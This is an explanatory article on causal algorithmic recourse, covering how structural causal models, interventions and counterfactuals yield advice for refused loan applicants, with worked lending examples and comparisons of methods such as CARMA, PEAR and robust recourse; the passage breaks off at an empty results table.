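# Causal algorithmic recourse with structural causal models and the CEVAE approach to hidden confounders

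## Algorithmic recourse and the causal terms it uses

Algorithmic recourse is a set of actions a person could take to reverse an unfavourable decision made by a predictive model. Banks use such models to choose whom to lend to, and employers, hospitals and courts use them in hiring, treatment and bail. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 28-year-old software engineer who is refused a mortgage. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan next time. Telling her what to do requires predicting the results of an action, so the advice is a causal claim, even if the bank's model contains only correlations.

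### Explanations, feasible changes and actions

Much of the early work in the field started from the "why". A counterfactual explanation is a feature vector (one person's inputs to the model, such as income, debt and age) that lies close to the person's own and that would have earned a favourable decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way to account for automated decisions under European data protection law without disclosing how the model works inside. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan at £45,000. To find such a vector they search for the nearest point x′ at which the model gives the wanted score, and they measure nearness by

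d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how widely feature k varies in the data. A sum of absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

The formula has no term for whether a person could make the change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, the nearest vector with an average prediction had an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28 and listed the student's race as white. The student could use this result to contest the prediction, because it shows that the model depends on race, but it is useless as advice because the student can't change their race.

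Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, closed this gap by searching only among changes that a person is able to make. They defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. Their search rules out changes to age, for example, and allows a person to gain a PhD but not lose one. It produces a "flipset", a list of changes, any of which would flip the decision. Their hypothetical applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The method covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It can also prove that no permitted change is enough, so an auditor can identify people who have no way to get approved while the bank uses that model. American law requires lenders to tell people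 the principal reason for a refusal, and Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a flipset to the notice, because the applicant may be unable to act on the reason alone.

A flipset is still a list of end values. Its calculation adds each change to the chosen feature and leaves the others as they were, which is usually called the assumption of independently manipulable features. Wachter and colleagues write the same condition into their definition, which supposes that "all other variables had remained constant". They did so deliberately, arguing that a person checking a file for errors does not need a causal model, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. That seems right for a mistyped income, because correcting the typo changes nothing else. But when a person sets out to earn more, the change has side effects, and advice that ignores them can demand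 too much effort or fail altogether. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate explanations, which give the point a person needs to reach, from recommendations, which give the actions that would take her there. Making a recommendation requires a model of how her features affect one another.

### Equations, graphs and interventions

The standard tool is the structural causal model, or SCM, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from older work in genetics and economics. It is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise terms. The noise term, written U, stands for everything outside the model that helps fix the variable's value. Take two variables from a loan file, the hours H that a person works each week and her monthly pay P in dollars:

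H := U_H
P := 80·H + U_P

Each additional weekly hour adds $80 to monthly pay, at $20 an hour over four weeks. U_H covers whatever determines a person's hours, such as childcare and available shifts, and U_P covers tips, bonuses and unpaid leave. The sign := shows the direction of causation, from hours to pay, so the second line can't be rearranged to claim that pay causes hours.

The causal graph of this model is a single arrow, H → P. In general, a causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation, and a missing arrow means that there is assumed to be no direct effect. The graph holds less information than the SCM because it omits the figure of 80 and the distributions of the noise terms. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) follows the common convention of drawing a double-headed arrow between two variables whose noise terms are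 correlated or shared. Many applications assume that all the noise terms are independent, so their graphs have no double-headed arrows.

An intervention, written do(H = 35), sets a variable by action. It replaces the equation for H with the constant 35 and leaves the equation for P unchanged. This assumes that the other equations still hold in the real world after the action, an assumption statisticians call autonomy or modularity. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that real systems do not always satisfy this assumption. For example, an employer who responds to a request for longer hours by cutting the hourly rate would violate it.

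Seeing a value and setting it can give different answers, and the two-line model is enough to show this. Suppose that hours average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, that U_P averages zero with a standard deviation of 300, and that both follow independent bell curves. Average pay is then $2,400. Among people whose pay happens to be $3,100, the average working week is

E[H | P = 3,100] = 30 + (80·5²) / (80²·5² + 300²) × (3,100 − 2,400) = 35.6 hours.

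If employers instead fixed everyone's pay at $3,100, the equation for H would not change, and average hours would be E[H | do(P = 3,100)] = 30. High pay is evidence of long hours but does not cause them. Similarly, Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases is not enough to determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

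### Three levels of causal question

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing questions are about what the data look like, such as how long people who earn $3,100 work. Doing questions are about what would follow from an action across a population. For example, if everyone worked 35 hours, average pay would be 80 × 35 = $2,800.

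Imagining concerns what would have happened to a particular person, given what did happen to her. If the applicant works 25 hours and earns $2,300, of which her hours account for $2,000, her own U_P must be $300. If her hours were set to 35 and her U_P stayed the same, she would earn $2,800 + $300 = $3,100. This is her structural counterfactual, the values that her features would take after an intervention with her noise terms held fixed. If the bank lends only to people who earn at least $3,000 a month, 35 hours would be enough for her, even though the population average suggests it would not. This answer assumes that her U_P will still be $300 when she applies again, which Plečko and colleagues do not take for granted.

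An action's interventional effect can be zero even when its counterfactual effect is large. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But the counterfactual effect is $10,000, because given that you called heads and lost, you would have won by calling tails.

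Data at one level usually cannot answer questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this holds for almost all SCMs in a precise measure-theoretic sense. Even a perfect randomised trial has this limit. If half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, the treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients, who would otherwise have stayed ill, and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both explanations fit the trial exactly, because no patient is in both arms. But for a patient who stayed ill without treatment, the first implies that treatment would have made no difference, and the second implies that it would have cured them.

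### Confounding and the effects of treatments

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, such as a treatment and its outcome. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people with more education are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so the difference in employment between participants and everyone else includes some of the effect of schooling. A hidden confounder is one that nobody measured, as motivation would be here if the records covered only schooling. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two dice, in which an observer sees only the sum and the difference of the two throws. Whenever the sum is 2, the difference is always 0, but misreporting the sum as 2 leaves the chance of a zero difference at 1/6, because the association comes entirely from the unseen dice.

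Statistical tests alone cannot reveal a hidden confounder. Pearl argues that confounding cannot be defined in terms of associations, and that correcting for it always requires a causal assumption that observational data cannot test. The effect of a wrong causal assumption does not shrink as the sample grows.

For a given treatment, Y(1) is a person's outcome with it and Y(0) is their outcome without it. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the difference in mean outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same difference among people with given features. It is an average over that group, though some machine-learning papers call it an individual treatment effect.

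A drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates these terms. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, none of the others do, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would, so the ATE is −0.15. The model's equations give a CATE of +0.30 for patients with high blood pressure and about −0.29 for the others. The doctors were therefore prescribing the drug mostly to patients it helps, but the raw comparison wrongly suggests that it improves survival on average.

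A quantity is identifiable if the available data together with the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. The ATE is identifiable if the recorded features L include enough of the common causes that, among people with the same L, who gets the treatment is as good as random, and if every such group contains both treated and untreated people. Wang and colleagues give the formula, in which A = 1 means treated:

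ATE = E_L { E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L) }

One compares treated with untreated people inside each group, then averages over the groups in proportion to their size. In the drug example, L is blood pressure, and the calculation gives −0.15 from the hospital's records alone. The hospital does not have to measure resistance, since it affects the prescription only through blood pressure. If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, resistance would be a hidden confounder and the ATE would no longer be identifiable. The survival figures would then fit any average effect between about −0.30 and +0.70, because the untreated patients might all have died or all have lived on the drug, and the treated patients might all have died or all have lived without it. The effect on a single patient, Y(1) − Y(0), usually cannot be determined even with good records, because only one of the two outcomes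 ever occurs.

The subject combines research on recourse, which studies how a person's own action would change her features and so the model's decision, with research on treatment effects, which studies how a treatment would change an outcome. In a structural causal model, an applicant working more hours and a patient taking a drug are both interventions. Recourse is more demanding in that it concerns one person and a choice among many possible actions, whereas a treatment study often has one treatment and reports an average.

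Hidden confounders, which are unmeasured common causes of other variables, threaten both algorithmic recourse and the estimation of treatment effects. Suppose that steady habits lead people to save and also to pay their bills on time. A lender's data will then show savers with clean payment records, and a refused applicant who reads this as advice may build up her savings without improving the rest of her file. CEVAE is one attempt to address the problem when estimating treatment effects. It is a neural model that tries to infer the hidden confounder from proxies, which are measured variables that carry noisy information about it.

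## Why advice that ignores causal links between features fails

Methods that assume independently manipulable features take the difference between a person's current features and the nearest approved vector and treat it as a list of things to do. For an applicant whom a bank judges on salary and savings, the assumption implies a causal graph with one arrow from each feature to the decision and none between the features:

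salary → decision ← savings

Plečko and colleagues draw the same graph for any number of features. If people save part of what they earn, the graph is missing an arrow from salary to savings. Advice based on the incomplete graph then requires too much of an applicant if the side effects help her application, and fails to get her the loan if they hurt it.

### Advice that costs more than it need

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves her if

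salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If nothing else changes, she can close the gap by earning $25,000 more or by saving $5,000 more, because the score counts each dollar of savings five times. The extra savings are the smaller change in percentage terms (20% versus 33%).

Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that savings := 0.3 × salary + U. Her noise term U is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If she earns $10,000 more and U stays the same, her savings rise to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and she gets the loan. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her score, one dollar directly and $1.50 through her savings. A $25,000 raise would also have been enough, but it is two and a half times what she needs.

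Saving an extra $5,000 also works, and whether it is worse advice than a $10,000 raise depends on how one measures effort. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, which makes the extra savings about twice as much effort as the raise. But someone who could borrow $5,000 from her family might well disagree. Whichever measure is used, a $25,000 raise is more than she needs.

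The same researchers compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset, using a graph in which gender and age affect the amount of credit, which in turn affects the repayment period. The lender's model classed one 32-year-old man, with $1,938 of credit over 24 months, as risky. The non-causal advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months, and it required 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the non-causal advice required on average 39% more effort when the lender used a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

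The direction of this result was certain in advance, because Karimi and colleagues search for the lowest-cost action that works in the causal model, and their search includes any non-causal advice that works. The percentages give an idea of the size of the difference, but they depend on the cost measure and on equations that the researchers fitted by linear regression. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that ignoring causal links can also make the list of changes longer than necessary, since a single action may change several features at once.

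### Advice that does not work

Plečko and colleagues give an example in which the side effect hurts the applicant. A bank grants a cash loan if the applicant's income V₁ exceeds her expenditure V₂ by at least 1, on an arbitrary scale. Her expenditure depends on her income through the equation V₂ := α·V₁ + U, where α is the share of each extra unit of income that she spends. Her income is 1 and her expenditure is 0.5, so she falls 0.5 short of the required gap. If income is the only feature she can change, the non-causal advice is to raise it by 0.5.

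But when her income rises by δ, her expenditure rises by αδ. The new gap is

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ

If the applicant spends a fraction α < 1 of any extra income, she must raise her income by δ = 0.5 / (1 − α) for the gap between her income and expenditure to reach the 1 that the bank requires. When α = 0.5, she needs a rise of 1, twice the advised 0.5. If she followed the advice, her income would be 1.5 and her expenditure 0.75, leaving a gap of only 0.75.

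| Share of extra income spent (α) | Rise in income she needs | Gap after the advised rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | no rise is enough | 0.50 |

The advice is the same in every row because the non-causal calculation treats α as zero. When α is 1, she spends all her extra income, so the gap stays the same. When α is above 1, earning more shrinks the gap, so the only change in income that could get her the loan is a decrease.

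Karimi and colleagues describe a similar failure in farming. A team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy and mainly controls where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might suggest a higher altitude. But the air may be about 1 °C cooler for every 100 metres of elevation, and the lower temperature may cancel the benefit, leaving the predicted yield unchanged. The paper gives no yield equation, so the example shows how the advice could fail but not how far short it would fall.

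One formula covers both the salary and the income examples. Suppose the lender's model adds up weighted features, with weight wⱼ on feature j, and suppose that raising feature j by one unit raises each other feature k by bₖ. If a person raises feature j by δ, her score changes by

(wⱼ + Σₖ wₖ·bₖ) · δ

The non-causal calculation counts only wⱼ·δ. In the salary example the bracket is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and in the income example it is 1 − α. If wⱼ is positive, the advised rise is too large when the sum over the other features is positive, and too small when that sum is negative. Even without the exact equations, a lender in the income example who knows that people spend more when they earn more can tell that a rise of 0.5 will not be enough.

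### When it is safe to ignore causal links

Karimi and colleagues prove a condition that holds for lenders' models of any form. A person who changes exactly the features on the non-causal list reaches the intended feature vector if and only if those changes affect no other feature. In the causal graph, this means that no path of arrows leads from a feature she changes to one she leaves alone. Non-causal advice therefore always works when no feature affects any other.

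In the salary example, the advice to save $5,000 more meets the condition because savings do not affect salary. The advice to earn $25,000 more doesn't meet it, but the applicant would still get the loan because she would overshoot the target. So the "only if" part concerns reaching the exact vector, and advice that breaks the condition may still succeed by luck. The proof also doesn't cover equations with flat stretches, where a cause can change a little without changing its effect.

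Advice that ignores causal links between features can fail when an applicant's action on one feature changes another. Correlation alone does not cause this failure. If steady habits explain both savings and clean payment records, saving more does not change an applicant's payment record, so the non-causal calculation correctly leaves it unchanged.

A person can also make the assumption true by keeping the other features constant. If the applicant earns 0.5 more and keeps her spending at exactly 0.5, she gets the cash loan. The non-causal calculation ignores the effort this takes because her spending does not change, although limiting her spending may be the hardest part of the plan. Similarly, the rice farmers would have to build a greenhouse to keep the temperature constant after moving uphill.

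*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes the assumption that features can be changed independently as typically violated in real-world settings. That is plausible for lending, where income, savings, debt and time in a job all affect one another.

### Other assumptions behind the advice

Even a correct graph of the features may not be enough to give good advice, because different actions can change the same feature and affect the other features differently. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment and advises an applicant to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, and the higher income may no longer get him the loan. If he waits for a raise from his current employer, his length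 of employment also grows, and a smaller raise than the advice specified may be enough.

Adding an arrow from income to length of employment would not solve this, because changing jobs for a higher income shortens length of employment, while waiting for a raise lengthens it. The model would have to represent the two as separate actions. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that some actions change several features at once and leave the problem to later work. If the advice mentions only income, the applicant may also not know that length of employment matters.

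Barocas and colleagues list three more assumptions:

- **The data alone can put features on a common scale.** One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the change is for him.
- **The decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life.** Advice to stay in a job longer is poor advice for someone who needs the better health insurance that another employer offers.
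- **The lender's model is stable, moves in one direction and gives a yes or no.** Lenders retrain their models. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that an applicant who overshoots does worse. And the changes that earn a high-interest loan may be of little use to someone who wants a low-interest one.

A structural causal model of the features does not remove any of these three, because it predicts her future features and does not include her effort or the lender's future decisions. Barocas and colleagues also argue that a lender would need to know a great deal about people's lives to give them suitable advice, and that collecting this information would invade their privacy.

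### The case for doing without a causal graph

The main defence of non-causal methods is that they need no causal graph, and people rarely know the true one. Wachter and colleagues make this case for a model that predicts diabetes from inputs such as number of pregnancies, age and body mass index, though they accept that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, might want a causal model. Karimi and colleagues concede that their method relies on a causal model that is seldom available, and Plečko and colleagues consider methods that need every equation in the causal model too demanding for most practical uses.

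Simple counterfactual explanations remain useful for auditing a file or a model, as Karimi and colleagues agree, but the case for using them as advice is weaker. Someone who tells the cash-loan applicant to earn 0.5 more is making a causal claim that her spending will not rise as a result. The adviser has to choose between a causal graph with no arrows and one whose arrows may be wrong, and for income and spending the graph with no arrows is less believable.

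The law could reduce the harm without any causal model. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve an applicant who makes the listed changes. They meant this to protect applicants if the lender's model changed, but a promise that listed only income would also protect the applicant if her spending rose. It would not help the person who earns $25,000 more when $10,000 would have been enough.

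*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) tries to model the side effects without a causal graph. It trains a neural network to predict how the rest of a person's file varies with the feature she acts on. On real datasets, its advice required smaller changes and was more realistic than that of earlier methods that keep advice close to the data distribution. However, patterns of variation don't show which feature causes which. In the salary data that Karimi and colleagues simulated, each extra dollar of savings goes with about $3.10 of extra salary, because high earners save more. If the applicant acted on her savings, a linear version of the method would therefore predict a higher salary too and advise her to save only about $3,080 more. But her salary would stay at $75,000, and her score would reach about $215,400,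 which is not enough.

Another option is to look for advice that works under every graph that fits the data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit two graphs equally well. In one, savings reduce debt, and in the other, debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because the direction of the arrow between them no longer matters once she has set both.

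One test used simulated loan applicants and four candidate graphs. When applicants could act on their savings directly, the search found an action that passed under all four graphs for 93.7% of them, and 98.7% of those actions succeeded in the model that generated the data. When they couldn't, it found such an action for only 20.0%.

A harder test had 20 features in a chain, 20 candidate graphs and 1,000 refused individuals. When Li and colleagues required an action to pass under every graph, 341 people got advice and it worked for 251. When they required it to pass under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people got advice and it worked for 184, although all 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. The looser rule allowed an action to fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. Their method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders,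 and its guarantee depends on the list of candidate graphs and the equations fitted to them.

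## Recourse as the cheapest intervention in a structural causal model

A lender that knew the true causal graph and every equation in it would not need to hedge between candidate graphs. It could predict where any action would leave an applicant and recommend the cheapest one that gets her approved. Karimi and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem, which they call recourse through minimal interventions:

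minimise cost(A; x) over all feasible actions A
subject to: h(x′) is favourable and x′ is plausible

Let x be the applicant's current feature vector and h the lender's model. An action A is a set of features to change, with a new value for each, and x′ is her structural counterfactual under A. An action is feasible if she could carry it out. A feature vector is plausible if people with those features exist. A higher credit score is plausible because many people have one, but an action that sets it is not feasible because she cannot set it directly.

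The cost covers only the features she acts on, not the resulting changes in other features, so the distance between x and x′ no longer matters.

### Three steps to a structural counterfactual

Solving the problem requires a way to compute x′ for any action. Karimi and colleagues use a three-step method due to Pearl:

1. **Abduction:** work back from the person's features to her noise terms.
2. **Action:** replace the equation of each feature she acts on with a constant.
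3. **Prediction:** recompute the other features in causal order, using the noise terms from the first step.

Take years of education E, and annual income I and savings S, both in thousands of dollars, with the equations

E := U₁
I := 4E + U₂
S := 0.5I + U₃

The lender approves anyone with I + 2S ≥ 130. An applicant has 12 years of education, an income of 50 and savings of 20. Her score is 50 + 40 = 90, so the lender refuses her.

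Abduction gives U₁ = 12, U₂ = 50 − 4 × 12 = 2 and U₃ = 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −5. She earns $2,000 more than her education alone would give in the model, and she has saved $5,000 less than her income alone would give. The method holds all three noise terms fixed when she acts.

Now suppose she raises her income to 70. The action step replaces the income equation with I := 70 and leaves the other two unchanged. In the prediction step, education stays at 12 because income does not affect it, and savings become 0.5 × 70 − 5 = 30. Her score is 70 + 60 = 130, which is just enough.

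If she studies for five more years instead, the income equation still applies and gives 4 × 17 + 2 = 70, and savings again become 30. If she raises her savings to 40, no other variable changes, because no arrow leaves savings.

| Action | E | I | S | I + 2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| do(S = 40) | 12 | 50 | 40 | 130 |
| do(I = 70) | 12 | 70 | 30 | 130 |
| do(E = 17) | 17 | 70 | 30 | 130 |

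An adviser who wrongly assumed her savings would stay at 20 would tell her to raise her income to 90, since 90 + 2 × 20 = 130. That is a raise of $40,000, when $20,000 would be enough. If she got the larger raise, her savings would rise to 40 and her score to 170. The adviser would also never suggest education, because education is not in the approval rule.

The opposite error is to read her savings equation backwards, as I = 2S + 10, and tell her to save only $10,000 more. Her income would stay at 50, so her score would reach only 110.

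The example also shows that the total change in her features can differ from the cost of the intervention. Earning more changes her salary and savings by a total of $30,000, while saving more changes her savings by $20,000. Yet each route requires her to make only $20,000 of changes herself, because a raise of that size also adds $10,000 to her savings.

### The closed form

In the example each noise term is simply added on, so that Xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ) + Uᵢ, where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of feature i. For models of this type Karimi and colleagues reduce the three steps to one formula. If she acts on feature i and changes it by δᵢ,

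x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ

and if she does not act on it,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(pa′ᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ)

where pa′ᵢ holds the new values of the causes. The noise term has dropped out, because it is the same before and after. For savings after the raise, the formula gives 20 + 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 50 = 30, as before. A solver can apply it feature by feature, starting from those with no causes, and it doesn't require the functions fᵢ to be linear.

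The three steps also work when the noise is not additive, provided that a person's features determine her noise terms uniquely. Suppose that savings were S := I × U₃, where U₃ is the share of a year's income that a person has saved. The applicant's share is 20/50 = 0.4. An income of 70 would bring savings of only 28 and a score of 126, so she would need to earn about 72.2. Both savings equations fit her current file perfectly. The advice therefore depends on the form of the equation as well as the graph, and a lender must usually learn the equations from data. Karimi and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the equations do not change.

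### Which actions are possible

A feature that a person cannot act on can still change if other features affect it, and Karimi and colleagues distinguish three cases.

Some features, such as race, are immutable. One proposal is that the solver should also rule out actions on any cause of an immutable feature, so fixing race also fixes birthplace. In the income example, a retired applicant on a fixed pension would have an immutable income. The rule would then stop the solver from recommending a degree based on an income equation that does not hold for her.

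Other features can change, but nobody can act on them directly. Examples are a credit score and the repayment period in the German credit experiment, which shortened only as a result of borrowing less. If the applicant has nobody to borrow from and cannot set her savings directly, do(S = 40) is unavailable, but her savings still rise when she earns more.

The remaining features can be acted on, sometimes only under certain conditions. For example, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a surgeon may operate only once a patient's blood pressure is under control. All of these restrictions are constraints on A in the optimisation problem.

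The form of the action matters too. An intervention do(S = 40) cuts the arrow from income to savings, so savings would stay at 40 whatever she earned. That is a poor description of someone who borrows money from her family and goes on putting aside part of her pay. Karimi and colleagues model such cases with an additive intervention, which shifts a feature and keeps its causes at work:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ(pa′ᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ)

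Sometimes only one form of intervention is possible. A dose of insulin adds to a patient's level without switching off the body's own regulation, so it can only be additive, whereas an amputation overrides every earlier cause. The solver cannot infer the form from the equations, so someone who understands the variable has to specify it in advance.

For an applicant who acts on savings alone, the two forms give the same answer, because her income has not changed. They differ when she changes both income and savings. Suppose she raises her income to 60 and sets her savings to 35. Her score is 60 + 70 = 130, and the changes add up to 10 + 15 = 25, more than the 20 that either change would take alone. The extra 5 comes from cutting the arrow, since the raise would have added $5,000 to her savings anyway. With an additive action, she raises her income by 10 and adds 10 to her savings from elsewhere,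 and her savings rise by the other 5 through the link, so she reaches the same point with a total change of 20.

### What an action costs

None of this settles which action is cheapest. Adding up raw changes gives 20 for savings, 20 for income and 5 for education, which makes five years of study look like the easy option only because the sum treats a year as equal to $1,000. Dividing by each feature's range, as Karimi and colleagues do, removes the units:

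cost(A; x) = Σ |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, summed over the features she acts on

Suppose education in the lender's data spans 10 years, income $100,000 and savings $80,000. The costs are 0.5 for education, 0.2 for income and 0.25 for savings, so the solver recommends the raise. If the data gains one customer with $400,000 in the bank, the range of savings becomes $400,000. Saving now costs 0.05 and becomes the recommendation, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

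The cost formula also affects how many changes she has to make. Many solvers use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Measured in thousands of dollars, a single change of 20 has a cost of 20, while two additive changes of 10 have a cost of √200 ≈ 14. A Euclidean cost therefore tends to spread the effort over several features. Some people would rather make one big change than two smaller ones, and the causal model does not affect which they prefer.

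This formulation also ignores time. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, proposes using the structure of the causal graph to include time in the cost of an action, and argues that an action's feasibility can depend on how long it takes. In the income example, do(E = 17) and do(I = 70) lead to the same income and savings, but the degree takes five years and affects them only once she has a new job. If she wants to buy a house next year, only raising her income or savings directly would help. Beretta's experiments on partly simulated data also suggest that methods which ignore time can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

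Beretta, whose thesis treats effort as subjective, doubts that any fixed formula can capture it. One response in the thesis is the Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool that lets people edit their own features, explore the model's decisions, and judge for themselves what they could manage. This removes the need for a cost function. But the tool has no causal model, so someone who enters a higher salary has to work out for herself how it would affect her savings.

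### Searching for the cheapest action

With three features and a linear rule, one can solve the problem by hand. The general problem is hard because a solver must choose which features to change and what values to give them. If it tries ten new values for each feature, plus leaving the feature unchanged, four features give 11⁴ − 1 = 14,640 possible actions and ten features give about 26 billion. For each action, the solver has to compute the structural counterfactual and run the lender's model on it, and it has to repeat the search for each applicant. Karimi and colleagues inserted their closed form into an existing solver for counterfactual explanations, which was enough for a four-feature version of the German credit data.

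*CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) replaces the separate search for each person with a neural network that is trained once, an approach called amortisation. All applicants share the same causal model and face the same lender's model, so the best action is a function of a person's features, which the network can learn.

CARMA uses a causal generative model, a neural network that Majumdar and Valera train beforehand on the data and the causal graph. This model performs abduction and prediction by converting a person's features into estimates of her noise terms and back. Two other networks choose the action. The mask network takes the estimated noise terms and outputs a probability of selecting each feature she can act on. The action network takes the noise terms and the selected features and outputs the size of the changes. The generative model then computes her new features, and the lender's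 model scores them.

Training adjusts the mask and action networks together to reduce the sum of three quantities:

- the cost of the proposed changes;
- a penalty when the new features fall short of a favourable decision by a set margin;
- a penalty when the selection probabilities stray from a preset value, normally 0.5.

Majumdar and Valera can compute all three for any refused applicant, so they don't need already solved cases. They do need to know how the lender's score responds to small changes in the features, which is easy for a lender to find out but would be difficult for an outsider.

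Their largest test used simulated loan data with seven features, four of them actionable, and 2,364 refused applicants held out from training. They compared CARMA with a search that used the true equations and ran separately for each person, and with DiCE-VAE, an earlier amortised method that ignores causal links.

| | Search with true equations | CARMA | DiCE-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | about 54 seconds | 1.17 milliseconds | 0.48 milliseconds |
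| Average cost (× 100) | 6.25 | 6.69 | 13.32 |
| Features acted on | 1.88 | 2.89 | 4 |
| Proposed actions that work under the true equations | 100% | 99.95% | not measured |

After training, CARMA was about 45,000 times as fast as the search, but its cost was 7% higher. On six smaller simulated datasets, it took around a millisecond, compared with 8 to 14 seconds for the search, and at least 99.7% of its actions worked. On two of the six, its average cost was lower than that of the search. This could not happen if the search were exact, so the search is only approximately optimal.

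CARMA recommends action on one more feature per person than the search does. It often selected education but changed it by almost nothing, and listing that change in a letter to an applicant would not help her. Majumdar and Valera also measured validity under favourable conditions, using the correct causal graph and simulated data without hidden confounders. The validity figure therefore shows that the networks search well, but not whether the advice would work for real borrowers.

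The solver that Li and colleagues published in November 2026 returns to searching separately for each person. For every permitted set of features, it starts from several trial values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the cost plus a penalty for falling short of approval. It checks each action it visits against fresh simulated outcomes and returns the lowest-cost action that passes. The small steps replace the grid of values, but the solver still searches the sets of features one at a time, so the number of sets remains a bottleneck. Unlike CARMA, it has no recommendation network to retrain when the lender changes its model.

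### Costs and limits that differ between people

Majumdar and Valera also showed that a lender can build preferences into training. They gave education a weight of 3, loan amount and income 2 each, and savings 1, to represent how hard each is to change. The share of recommendations that involved education fell from 42% to 11%, and the average number of features per person fell from 2.89 to 2.26. But the weights were the same for everyone.

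*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) introduced PEAR, which estimates a person's costs by asking them several rounds of questions and lets the cost of changing one feature depend on the others. In tests with ten rounds, PEAR found working advice for more users than competing methods did, and its advice had a substantially lower cost on average than that of methods that ignore individual preferences. The exception on cost was a hard version of a credit dataset, where one competing method gave lower-cost advice but found working advice for only 22% of users, compared with 58% for PEAR.

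*From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, published in April 2026, separates hard constraints, the features a given person cannot act on, from soft constraints, the person's preferences among the rest. It proposes asking for both before computing any advice. People mark the features they cannot change and then rank or score the others by difficulty, and the scores become weights in a personal cost function.

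In the income example, suppose the applicant gives income a weight of 3 and savings a weight of 1. With the original ranges, the raise then has a cost of 0.6 and saving has a cost of 0.25, so the advice switches to saving. Suppose instead that she cares for a relative and can neither work more nor study. Only do(S = 40) is left, and if she has no source for the money, she has no recourse.

The same paper measured how often this happens on the simulated loan data, where four features could in principle be changed. For each person, it randomly chose which of the four she could actually change. It compared an exhaustive search that used the true equations with iCARMA, a version of CARMA that takes each person's constraints and weights as inputs. The search accepted only plausible outcomes, meaning new features at least as probable in the data as the person's current ones. iCARMA was trained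 to favor plausible outcomes but was not required to produce them.

| Features each person can change | Search: people with working advice | iCARMA: people with working advice | iCARMA: plausible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
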